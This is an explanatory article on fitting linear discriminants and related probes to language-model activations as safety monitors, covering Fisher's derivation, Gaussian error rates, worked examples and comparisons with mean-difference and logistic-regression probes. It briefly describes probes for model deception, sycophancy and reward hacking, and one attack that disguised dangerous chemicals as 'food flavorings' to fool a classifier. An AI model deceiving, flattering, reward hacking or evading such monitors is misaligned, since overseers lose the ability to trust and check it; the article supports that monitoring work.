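# Linear discriminants as safety probes on language-model activations, and the limits of their Gaussian and equal-covariance assumptions

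## What does it mean to fit a linear discriminant to a language model's activations?

A linear discriminant is a classifier from classical statistics. It multiplies each measurement of an item by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and assigns the item to one of two groups depending on whether the total is above or below a cut-off. A botanist might use one to tell two species of iris apart by the length and width of their petals. In AI safety, the measurements are a language model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a piece of text, and the two groups are safe and unsafe. Researchers call a small classifier a probe when it is trained on a model's activations while the model itself stays fixed.

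*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes to study image classifiers, before such probes were used in safety work. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier at each of many depths in a network, without changing the network itself. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. A later layer cannot contain more information about the photograph than the pixels do, but it can hold that information in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. People who build safety probes assume that language models do the same with information about harm.

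### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models process text as tokens, which are common words and fragments of words. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and a token covers just under four characters of English on average. The model replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models use this design, called the transformer.

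Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each token the "residual stream" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers added. Components called attention heads also copy information from earlier tokens' vectors into the current token's vector, so a probe on the last token of a sentence can use information about the whole sentence.

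An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. Its length varies by model. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) probed twelve small models whose activations have between 896 and 2,048 numbers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, and the largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers and 16,384 numbers per activation. A 500-token conversation with the 8-billion-parameter model therefore produces 16,000 activations, or about 65 million numbers, which a probe has to reduce to one number.

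Fitting a linear probe means finding a direction in activation space, given by a vector w with one weight per coordinate, such that the score w·x tends to be high for unsafe activations x and low for safe ones. There is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean "harmful", because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space along with the matrices that act on it would not change the model's behavior.

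Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the transformer architecture more or less forces features to be readable by a weighted sum, even though the transformer itself is nonlinear. Some parts of a transformer, including the last step that turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token, apply only a linear map to the residual stream. A feature that passes through such a map has to lie along directions that stay the same from one context to the next. To test this, they trained a small transformer on modular division and swapped its linear last step for a nonlinear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some other runs the model happened to learn a more regular solution, and the linear probe worked in exactly those runs.

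The argument seems sound for features that the model itself reads out linearly, but "this request is dangerous" may not be one of them. It also concerns only directions, not how activations scatter around them, and the linear discriminant's assumptions are about that scatter.

### From labelled text to an alarm

Fitting a probe starts with examples of both classes. Llorente-Saguer used only 100 harmful requests from a dataset called AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions from one called Alpaca. The AdvBench requests all end in a full stop and most of the Alpaca instructions do not, so a classifier that checks only the final punctuation mark separates the two almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before fitting anything. Other differences, in length, topic or tone, are harder to notice, and a probe will use any of them to separate the classes.

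The next step is to run the model on each text and record the activations at a chosen layer, which researchers select in different ways. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, chose a layer a little under halfway up the model in advance and later confirmed that it was almost as good as the best one. Llorente-Saguer tried every layer and kept the one that best separated a held-out set of examples.

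Each text now has as many activations as it has tokens, and the discriminant needs one vector per text. Turning many vectors into one is called pooling. Three simple rules are to keep the last token's activation, to average over all tokens, or to take a maximum. Their weaknesses differ. Suppose that 20 tokens in a 10,000-token document score 10 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.02, so the harmful passage all but vanishes, while the maximum is 10. But a maximum also lets one stray token condemn a harmless document. "Maximum" is ambiguous as well: McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, score every token and keep the highest score, whereas Llorente-Saguer takes the largest value of each coordinate separately, which gives a vector that may belong to no token at all. (With averaging the order makes no difference, because the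 score of an average is the average of the scores.)

No single rule for choosing or combining tokens works best in every setting. McKenzie and colleagues found that last-token probes did consistently poorly in their comparison, where the relevant clues were spread across a conversation. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token worked better than a maximum over tokens for detecting truthfulness and sentiment. Llorente-Saguer found that last-token detection improved on all four models tested when the prompt was put in the model's chat format, which placed the last token just before the start of the reply.

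The pooling rule affects both the direction a discriminant finds and how well that direction detects harm. At the same layer of the same models, Llorente-Saguer's maximum and last-token rules gave harm directions about 73 degrees apart, though both detected harmful prompts well. Two unrelated directions in such a space would be close to 90 degrees apart. It therefore makes little sense to speak of a single harm direction in a model, and any claim about whether activations are Gaussian has to specify which pooled vectors it covers.

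Fitting the direction requires the mean and covariance matrix of each class. The mean μ is the average activation, coordinate by coordinate. The covariance matrix describes the spread around that mean, and its entry for coordinates i and j is the average of (xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ). The diagonal entries, where i = j, are the variances of the individual coordinates. An off-diagonal entry is positive if the two coordinates tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The linear discriminant is w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the unsafe and safe means and Σ, the pooled covariance, is the average of the two classes' covariance matrices. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary widely within the classes.

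The covariance is the hard part to estimate. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Sadeghi and Becker, who fitted discriminants to three models, had fewer examples than coordinates. A covariance matrix estimated from so few examples has no inverse, so they had to modify it before they could use the formula. Many probes omit the covariance correction, and this is not always clear from their names. For example, the direction that Llorente-Saguer labels "LDA", the usual abbreviation for linear discriminant analysis, is just the difference between the means.

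The probe scores new text using the same layer and pooling rule as in fitting, and raises an alarm if w·x exceeds a threshold. The score has no natural unit. Sadeghi and Becker report that the average variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model, so a threshold from one model can't be reused in another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that even within one model, a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another.

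### Harmful prompts, harmful outputs and misbehaving models

"Unsafe" can mean at least three things here, and people often run them together.

The simplest target is a harmful prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The label depends only on the request, so a harmful request counts even if the model refuses it. These requests are hard to identify because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. Harmful and benign prompts probably resemble each other in every domain. For example, the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer* flagged between 29% and 42% of a set of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

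For harmful outputs, by contrast, the label depends on what the model wrote. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) labels the whole exchange between user and model, after finding that attackers could get a model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless without the question. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) also gives its probes both the prompt and the response, with positive scores for unsafe responses. Timing is a further difficulty, because a developer wants to interrupt a harmful answer while the model is still writing it, and the first hundred tokens may be harmless. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety classifier with one component for the user's prompt and another that classifies each token of the response as it appears.

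A model can also misbehave when the user has asked for nothing wrong. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) examines deception and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. In the sycophancy data, a self-described geography professor asserts that Bishkek is in Germany, and the model either agrees or answers Kyrgyzstan. In the deception pairs, one system prompt describes an honest assistant and the other a deceptive one, and both are followed by the same unfinished true statement about Pluto. The probe receives only the activations on that statement. Because the words are identical, any difference must come from what the model has carried forward from the system prompt. *Breaking Bad* (2026) examines an internal state that precedes reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its task is scored instead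 of solving the task.

A probe may target harmful prompts, harmful outputs or bad behaviour by the model, and doing well on one of these is weak evidence about the others. If a user asks for malware and the model refuses, the prompt is harmful but the output and the model's behaviour are fine. If the model flatters a professor, only its behaviour is at fault. Some probes have none of these targets. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, detect "high-stakes" conversations, which include entirely proper requests for medical advice.

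### Counting the errors

Take a probe for harmful prompts and ten prompts with invented scores.

| Prompt | True label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write ransomware to lock a hospital's files | unsafe | 9.1 |
| Draft a fake email from a bank to steal passwords | unsafe | 7.4 |
| How do I kill a Python process? | safe | 6.8 |
| Help me read my partner's messages in secret | unsafe | 6.2 |
| What happened in the Tokyo subway attack? | safe | 4.9 |
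| Write a poem that explains how to forge a prescription | unsafe | 4.1 |
| Summarise this contract | safe | 3.5 |
| Fix the bug in my sorting function | safe | 2.7 |
| Translate this menu into French | safe | 2.2 |
| Suggest a name for a kitten | safe | 1.0 |

With the threshold at 6, the probe flags the four highest-scoring prompts. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of unsafe prompts flagged, which here is three out of four, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe prompts flagged, which is one out of six, or 17%. Raising the threshold can reduce false positives, but it can also reduce recall. At 7, the probe no longer flags the safe prompt about Python, but recall drops to 50%. At 4, it flags all four unsafe prompts, along with a third of the safe ones.

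AUROC evaluates the scores without a threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe item scores above a random safe one. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one unsafe and one safe prompt, and the unsafe prompt scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare probes whose scores have different units.

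A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most harmful requests when its false-positive rate is kept low. A service that handles millions of harmless requests cannot flag 17% of them, or even 5%, so it needs a detector with good recall at a very low false-positive rate. Llorente-Saguer tested ShieldGemma, a separate safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, and measured an AUROC of 0.94 but a recall of only 30% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

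Performance in that regime depends on the far tail of the safe scores. Under a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, a quantity lies more than three standard deviations from its mean only about three times in a thousand. A vector is Gaussian if every weighted sum of its coordinates follows a bell curve, and its mean and covariance then determine its whole distribution. Since a probe score is a weighted sum of activations, a developer could calculate the false-positive rate at any threshold without waiting to observe rare cases if the safe activations were Gaussian.

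### Why developers want them, and what needs explaining

The main attraction of a probe is that it adds little computation. A developer who checks every conversation with a second language model of similar ability may double the computing bill. A probe reuses activations that the model has "already generated", as Kramár and colleagues put it, so the only extra work is running the probe itself. For a linear probe on one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this means about 4,096 multiplications and as many additions per token. For a larger probe that takes in 4,096 numbers from each of 46 layers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. A developer can therefore use a probe to score every token of all traffic and run the separate classifier only on text that looks suspicious. Google and Anthropic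 have both built systems that use probes in this way.

All of this holds for any weighted sum, however one chose the weights. A theorem justifies the discriminant's weights in particular. If the safe and unsafe activations are both Gaussian and have the same covariance, no classifier, linear or not, makes fewer errors. Nobody trains language models to satisfy either condition, yet probes often work, including many whose makers never computed a covariance matrix. This raises the question of which parts of the classical justification a working probe needs. The theorem supplies a direction, a threshold and predicted error rates, and these need not all be wrong if the assumptions fail.

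## When is a linear discriminant the best possible classifier?

The formula w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) has two derivations. The first assumes almost nothing about the data and yields only a direction. The second assumes that both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, and it also yields a threshold, a probability for each item and an error rate. People who call the linear discriminant "optimal" usually have the second derivation in mind, but their data often satisfy only the assumptions of the first.

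### Fisher's derivation

The British statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the method to tell species of iris apart. Fisher (1936), in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, had four measurements of each flower and looked for the weighted sum that made the gap between two species' mean scores as large as possible, relative to the standard deviation of the scores within a species. Squaring that ratio gives Fisher's criterion:

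J(w) = (w·μ₁ − w·μ₀)² / (wᵀΣw)

The numerator is the squared gap between the mean scores. The denominator is the variance of the score within a class (wᵀ is w written as a row, so wᵀΣw is a single number). Doubling w doubles both the gap and the standard deviation, which leaves J unchanged, so the criterion determines only the direction of w.

To find the direction w that maximizes J, let δ = μ₁ − μ₀ and change coordinates so that the classes spread equally in every direction. Let Σ^½ be the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ, and let u = Σ^½w and v = Σ^−½δ. Then w·δ = u·v and wᵀΣw = u·u, so J = (u·v)²/(u·u), which is the squared length of v times the squared cosine of the angle between u and v. J is largest when u points along v. Then Σ^½w is a multiple of Σ^−½δ, so w is a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ. The maximum of J is the squared length of v, or δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. This is Δ², the square of the Mahalanobis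 distance between the two means, which measures their distance in units of the spread in each direction.

This argument requires the means and covariances to exist and Σ to be invertible, but it does not assume that the data are Gaussian. As Mardia (2023) notes in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, Fisher set up the problem without assuming any distribution. He introduced normality later, to calculate how often the rule would misclassify a flower and to test a hypothesis about the genetic origin of one of the species. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use Fisher's criterion to compute the direction between language-model representations with and without a behaviour such as sycophancy. They treat a gap between the means as meaningful only if it is large relative to the variation within the classes.

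Ordinary regression finds the same direction, as Fisher (1938) showed in *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements*. Give every item in one class one number and every item in the other class another number, and fit these numbers to the measurements by least squares. The regression weights b then solve (S + c·ddᵀ)b = c·d, where S is the within-class covariance in the sample, d is the difference between the sample means and c is a positive constant. But ddᵀb is just d multiplied by a number. Moving it to the right-hand side leaves Sb equal to a multiple of d, so b is a multiple of S⁻¹d. A probe that someone trained by least squares on labels of 0 and 1 therefore has the direction of a linear discriminant, whatever its maker calls it. (Fisher pooled the two classes in proportion to their size, which matches the plain average of their covariances when the classes are equally large.)

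Fisher wrote that the function discriminates "better than any other linear function", which is true if "better" means a higher J. But a higher J need not mean fewer errors. Suppose the first of two independent measurements is 1 for unsafe items and −1 for safe ones, except that in 1% of each class a glitch replaces it with 100 or −100 at random. The second measurement follows a bell curve with variance 1 in each class, and its class means are 2 apart. The glitches raise the variance of the first measurement to about 100, so Fisher's direction gives it a hundredth of the weight of the second. With equally common classes, the resulting rule misclassifies about 16% of items, while a rule that uses only the sign of the first measurement would misclassify 0.5%.

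### Bayes' rule with two Gaussians

The second derivation starts from errors. If a classifier labels an activation x unsafe, the chance that it is wrong is the probability that x is safe, and vice versa. The classifier with the fewest errors therefore picks the more probable class for each x. This is true whatever the distributions are, but nobody knows the probabilities, so calculating them requires assumptions about the distributions.

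Let p₁(x) and p₀(x) be the densities of unsafe and safe activations, π₁ the base rate of unsafe items, and π₀ = 1 − π₁. By Bayes' rule, x is more likely to be unsafe when π₁p₁(x) exceeds π₀p₀(x), or, taking logarithms, when

ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x)) > ln(π₀/π₁)

The left side is the log-likelihood ratio. Adding ln(π₁/π₀) to it gives the log-odds that x is unsafe. Gyamfi, Brusey and colleagues (2017), in *Linear classifier design under heteroscedasticity in Linear Discriminant Analysis*, work it out for two Gaussian classes ("heteroscedasticity" means unequal covariances). A Gaussian density with mean μ and covariance Σ is proportional to |Σ|^−½ exp(−D²/2), where |Σ| is the determinant of Σ and D² = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) is the squared Mahalanobis distance from x to the mean. With D₁ and D₀ for the distances to the unsafe and safe means, each using its own class's covariance, the log-likelihood ratio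 is

½D₀² − ½D₁² + ½ln(|Σ₀|/|Σ₁|)

Multiplying out D₁² gives a quadratic term xᵀΣ₁⁻¹x, a linear term −2μ₁ᵀΣ₁⁻¹x and a constant, and D₀² has the same form. If the covariances differ, the quadratic terms remain and the boundary is generally curved. If they are equal, the two quadratic terms are identical and cancel, and the logarithm of the determinants is zero. What remains is

w·x − ½w·(μ₀ + μ₁), with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

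So the best possible classifier flags x when its score w·x exceeds the Bayes-optimal threshold

t = ½w·(μ₀ + μ₁) + ln(π₀/π₁)

The first part of t is the score of the midpoint between the two means. The second part raises the threshold if unsafe items are the rarer class.

Fisher's formulation gives the same direction for w as the Gaussian one, and Porter and Narsky (2013) call the two equivalent in *Statistical Analysis Techniques in Particle Physics*, but the Gaussian derivation also fixes the length of w. At that length, a one-unit increase in the score raises the log-odds by one unit, so the term ln(π₀/π₁) is in the same units as the score. Someone who rescales w to length 1, as is common with activation directions, has to rescale that term by the same factor.

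The base rate is also easy to get wrong. The textbook version of the rule, reproduced in Fox's (2013) lecture slides, calculates the log term from the numbers of training examples in the two classes. If a safety researcher trains on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, the log term is zero, which is correct only if half of real traffic is harmful.

### From separation to error rate

The same assumptions give the error rate without any test data. Within each class, the activations are Gaussian, so the scores are too. Their variance is wᵀΣw, which for w = Σ⁻¹δ equals δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = Δ². The gap between the two classes' mean scores is w·δ, which is also Δ². Since the standard deviation is Δ, the means are Δ standard deviations apart.

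With equal base rates, the threshold is halfway between the means, Δ/2 standard deviations from each. A safe item is a false positive if its score is more than Δ/2 standard deviations above the safe mean, which happens with probability Φ(−Δ/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The probe misses unsafe items at the same rate, so Φ(−Δ/2) is also the overall error rate. For other base rates, the false-positive rate is Φ(−Δ/2 − L/Δ) and the share of unsafe items missed is Φ(−Δ/2 + L/Δ), where L = ln(π₀/π₁).

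Under these assumptions Δ also determines AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe score exceeds a random safe one. The difference between the two scores is Gaussian with mean Δ² and variance 2Δ², so the AUROC is Φ(Δ/√2).

| Separation Δ | Error rate with equal base rates | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.760 | 9% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.921 | 37% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.983 | 75% |
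| 4 | 2.3% | 0.998 | 95% |

Unlike the raw score, Δ has no units. Δ stays the same under every invertible linear transformation of the measurements, as Fisher observed of Mahalanobis's measure. We can therefore compare the separation in a Llama model with that in a Gemma model, although their raw scores are not comparable.

A small sample can't confirm a very low predicted error rate. The iris figures in Fisher's 1938 paper, which come from a hundred flowers, imply a Δ of about 10 between *Iris setosa* and *Iris versicolor*, and the formula then gives an error rate of about two in ten million. Mardia tested each species for skewness and for unusually heavy or light tails and found no significant departure from a Gaussian, but fifty flowers per species are too few to reveal much about events that rare.

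Llorente-Saguer's results for ShieldGemma allow a rougher check. If ShieldGemma's scores had followed two bell curves of equal width, its AUROC of 0.94 would mean a Δ of about 2.2 and a recall of about 45% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The measured recall was 30%. This doesn't test the theorem, because ShieldGemma is not a linear discriminant, but it shows that a calculation that assumes bell curves of equal width can be too optimistic at low false-positive rates.

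### A worked example

In a two-dimensional example, safe activations have mean μ₀ = (0, 0) and unsafe ones have mean μ₁ = (1, 1). In both classes the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 9, so the shared covariance matrix is Σ = diag(1, 9).

The inverse of Σ is diag(1, 1/9), so w = (1, 1/9). The means differ equally in both coordinates, but the second coordinate has nine times the variance, so it gets a ninth of the weight. For equal base rates, the threshold is the score at the midpoint between the means, (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.5 + 0.5/9 = 0.556. The squared separation is 1 + 1/9 = 1.11, so Δ is about 1.05 and the error rate is Φ(−0.527), or about 29.9%.

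Other directions have higher error rates. Along the plain mean difference (1, 1), the mean scores are 2 apart but the standard deviation is √10, or 3.16, and the error rate rises to 37.6%. Ignoring the second coordinate gives 30.9%. In this example, giving the noisy coordinate full weight increases the error rate much more than ignoring it does.

The activation (2, −3) is closer in ordinary distance to the safe mean than to the unsafe one (√13 against √17), so the mean-difference rule classifies it as safe. The linear discriminant classifies it as unsafe, because its score of 2 − 3/9 = 1.67 is well above the threshold of 0.556. In Mahalanobis distance the activation is closer to the unsafe mean, because −3 is only one standard deviation from the safe mean in the second coordinate, while 2 is two standard deviations away in the first. The log-odds are 1.67 − 0.556 = 1.11, so the probability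 that the item is unsafe is about 75%.

If only one item in ten is unsafe, the log term is ln 9, or 2.20, and the threshold rises to 2.75. The false-positive rate falls to about 0.5%, but recall falls to 6%. The overall error rate is 9.8%, against 10% for a classifier that never flags anything. The threshold is still optimal in the theorem's sense, but when separation is weak and harm is rare, the classifier with the fewest errors flags almost nothing. A developer who considers a missed attack worse than a false alarm needs a threshold that weights the two errors accordingly.

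### Four claims in one

"LDA is optimal" can mean that w is the best direction for a linear rule, that no boundary of any shape would do better, that the threshold is in the right place, or that the probabilities are correct. All four are true when the classes are Gaussian with equal covariances. Each can also be true without those conditions, and some can fail while others hold.

The direction w always maximises J. It is also the best direction for minimising errors when the classes are Gaussian with equal covariances, because the error rate then depends on the direction only through the separation of the scores. The same can be true of distributions with heavier tails. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (Feng, 2026) describes a family that keeps the Gaussian geometry of centre and spread but allows many kinds of tails. If both classes have the same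 single-peaked distribution of this kind around different centres, and equal base rates, w still gives the fewest errors. When Gaussian classes have unequal covariances, the best linear rule generally has a different direction. Gyamfi and colleagues explain that no closed formula gives this direction, so a developer has to search for it.

The claim that the discriminant is best among boundaries of any shape is much stronger, because it covers every classifier on the same activations. It holds if the log-odds are a linear function of x with the same direction and threshold as the discriminant. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Linear Methods for Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, notes that a boundary is linear as long as some monotone transformation of the class probability is linear.

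When the log-odds are linear, some linear rule is the best possible classifier, but the formula Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) may not give that rule. Suppose two independent coordinates follow exponential distributions, with means (1, 1) for safe items and (2, 4) for unsafe ones. The log-odds are exactly linear and give the second coordinate one and a half times the weight of the first. The discriminant gives the second coordinate slightly less weight than the first, because the two classes have different covariances and their average matches neither. Logistic regression also assumes linear log-odds, but it fits the weights directly and would recover the right direction from enough data.

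Even when its scores are Gaussian, a linear discriminant may not be the best possible classifier. Suppose the worked example had a third, independent coordinate that follows a standard normal distribution for safe items and is exactly 1 or −1, with equal probability, for unsafe ones. This coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes, so the covariances are still equal and the discriminant gives it no weight. The scores are still Gaussian, and the predicted error rate of 29.9% is still correct. Yet a classifier that checks whether the third coordinate is exactly 1 or −1 makes no mistakes. A histogram of scores can therefore confirm a probe's error rates without showing whether the probe ignores useful information in the activations.

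Once w is fixed, by contrast, the errors at any threshold depend only on the two classes' distributions of the score w·x, and the activations themselves can have any shape. *STAT 802 Multivariate Analysis* (2003), a set of lecture notes, shows the simplest case, in which the classes are equally common and their scores follow bell curves of equal width. The threshold with the fewest errors is then where the curves cross, halfway between their means. The halfway point is also right for many other pairs of curves, such as two copies of any symmetric curve with a single peak. But the log term shifts the threshold by the correct amount only if the log-odds rise by one for each unit of score near the threshold. A developer with enough labelled examples can avoid relying on these conditions by trying every threshold on held-out scores. The score may also be closer to a bell curve than any single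 coordinate is, because it adds up thousands of them, though not if a few coordinates dominate the sum.

Correct probabilities are the hardest requirement for a score to meet, because the log-odds have to be right at every value and not just at the threshold. Lakkapragada (2026), in *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis*, measured both accuracy and calibration in simulations with non-Gaussian classes. On exponential data, the linear discriminant classified 68.9% of items correctly and logistic regression 69.2%, but the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies was 5.8 percentage points for the discriminant and 2.5 for logistic regression. On Weibull data, the log-odds rose with the cube of the measurement. A single cut-off was still the best rule, and every method reached 87.2% accuracy. However, the probabilities from the discriminant and from logistic regression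 were both off by more than four percentage points, and training on up to 10,000 examples did not help.

These simulations use a single measurement, so their near-identical accuracies are less reassuring for a probe on thousands of coordinates, which can also get the direction wrong. The theorem also assumes that the true means and covariance are known. Using estimates instead makes little difference with four measurements on each of a hundred flowers. But when a covariance matrix with 8.4 million entries is estimated from a few hundred labelled prompts, the estimated w can be far from the true one even if both classes are perfectly Gaussian. A simpler formula with fewer quantities to estimate may then make fewer errors.

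## Why do most safety probes use a mean difference or logistic regression instead?

Most of the difficulty in fitting a linear discriminant comes from estimating the covariance matrix Σ, which the two most common alternatives don't use. A mean-difference probe uses μ₁ − μ₀ as its direction. A logistic-regression probe is fitted without estimating the means or Σ, by choosing the weights that best predict the labels. All three probes score an activation with a weighted sum, so they take the same compute to run, but they differ in how much has to be learned from the training examples.

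| Probe | Direction | Numbers to estimate for 4,096 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | μ₁ − μ₀ | 8,192 (two means) |
| Linear discriminant | Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) | about 8.4 million (two means and a covariance) |
| Logistic regression | whichever weights fit the labels best | 4,097 (the weights and a constant) |

### How the three probes are related

The linear discriminant points in the same direction as the mean difference when the covariance is spherical, which means that activations vary equally in every direction. Then Σ = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ only divides μ₁ − μ₀ by σ². The two directions also agree if μ₁ − μ₀ lies along a principal axis of Σ, because Σ⁻¹ then changes only its length.

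In other cases the mean difference loses some separation. In the earlier example with variances 1 and 9, it made errors 37.6% of the time, against 29.9% for the discriminant. The mean scores were 1.05 standard deviations apart along the discriminant and only 0.63 apart along the mean difference, a loss of 40%, which is the largest possible with these variances. In general, if the variance of the activations is κ times as large in their most variable direction as in their least variable one, the mean difference keeps at least 2√κ/(1 + κ) of the separation, by Kantorovich's inequality. This lower bound is 0.6 for κ = 9, but only 0.2 for κ = 100 and 0.02 for κ = 10,000.

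Logistic regression takes the log-odds to be linear, b + w·x, without assuming anything about how the activations themselves are distributed. It picks b and w to minimize the sum, over all training examples, of

ln(1 + exp(−y(b + w·x)))

where y is 1 for unsafe examples and −1 for safe ones. An example far on the correct side of the boundary adds almost nothing to this sum, so the fit depends mainly on examples that are close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. Rubinstein and Hastie (1997), in *Discriminative vs Informative Learning*, call this approach discriminative, and contrast it with "informative" methods such as the linear discriminant, which learn the density of each class. Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, put logistic regression halfway between the linear discriminant and methods like the support vector machine, which places the boundary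 without modelling any probabilities.

Logistic regression can end up close to either the mean-difference probe or the linear discriminant, depending on the strength of its penalty on large weights, which papers often mention only in passing. Researchers usually penalize the squared length of w. If the penalty is very strong, w stays near zero and the model predicts nearly the same probability for every example. The weights then point along the mean difference, μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average unsafe activation and μ₀ the average safe one. With a weak penalty, plenty of data and Gaussian classes with equal covariances, they point along the linear discriminant's direction, Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

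### Mass-mean probing

Several later papers take their mean-difference probe from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which calls it a mass-mean probe. To test whether Llama 2 models represent truth along a single direction, Marks and Tegmark used simple statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China." They recorded the activation at the closing punctuation mark, where earlier experiments had suggested that the model stores information about the whole statement.

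One argument against logistic regression is that it can pick a tilted direction even when no other feature is correlated with truth. For example, say each activation has two coordinates, and true statements have (1, 0) added to them while false ones have it subtracted. A second feature, such as formality, adds f × (1, 1), where f is spread evenly between −3 and 3 in both classes. Formality averages out, so the mean difference is (2, 0), which is exactly the truth direction. But classifying by the first coordinate alone gets a third of the statements wrong, because that coordinate equals ±1 plus f. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels f and separates the classes perfectly. Logistic regression therefore converges on (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the truth direction. The linear discriminant does the same once a little noise makes the covariance matrix Σ invertible.

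The direction (1, −1) is clearly better for an alarm, but it has a side effect in steering, where researchers add a vector to the activations to change what the model does. Adding (1, −1) is the same as adding (1, 0) twice and subtracting (1, 1) once, so it turns a false statement into a true one and also makes it less formal.

Marks and Tegmark used two versions of their probe. When the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements, they multiplied the mean difference by the inverse covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹, which they point out is linear discriminant analysis. They also prove that logistic regression with unlimited data finds the same direction for two balanced Gaussian classes with equal covariances. On other datasets they used the plain mean difference, presumably because a covariance measured on statements about cities may be wrong for statements about numbers.

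The mean difference was a worse classifier than logistic regression in the 7-billion-parameter model, but in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models the two performed about equally well on new datasets. In both larger models, every type of probe trained on comparisons between numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") was more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean.

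The steering results were less even. Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the model's verdict moved. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did genuinely true ones, or the reverse. With probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, the results were:

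| Model | Probe | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B | Logistic regression | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 70B | Mean difference | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Across four sets of training statements and both models, the mean difference had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons with logistic regression.

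There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, each direction was scaled so that, according to the probe itself, the push would turn the average false statement into the average true one. This makes the push shorter the further a direction tilts away from the mean difference, which may partly explain logistic regression's weaker effect. Second, the mean difference between likely and unlikely text classifies truth poorly but still had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13-billion-parameter model, so a large effect on the model's verdict doesn't prove that a direction represents truth.

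### What later comparisons found

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four types of probe (mean difference, logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network) on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The results depended more on the model than on the type of probe. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B and succeeded on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, although success only required an AUROC above 0.5. From the chat version of Llama 2 13B upward, Bao and colleagues found negligible differences between the four probes.

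The mean difference may transfer better than logistic regression in some cases. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares the two on medical questions, using probes trained on textbook-style wording and tested on other styles. Their AUROC was similar in every style except "note", where the mean difference scored higher in all four models, by 0.07 on average. This may be because the mean difference fits fewer details of the training data, so a change in wording affects it less.

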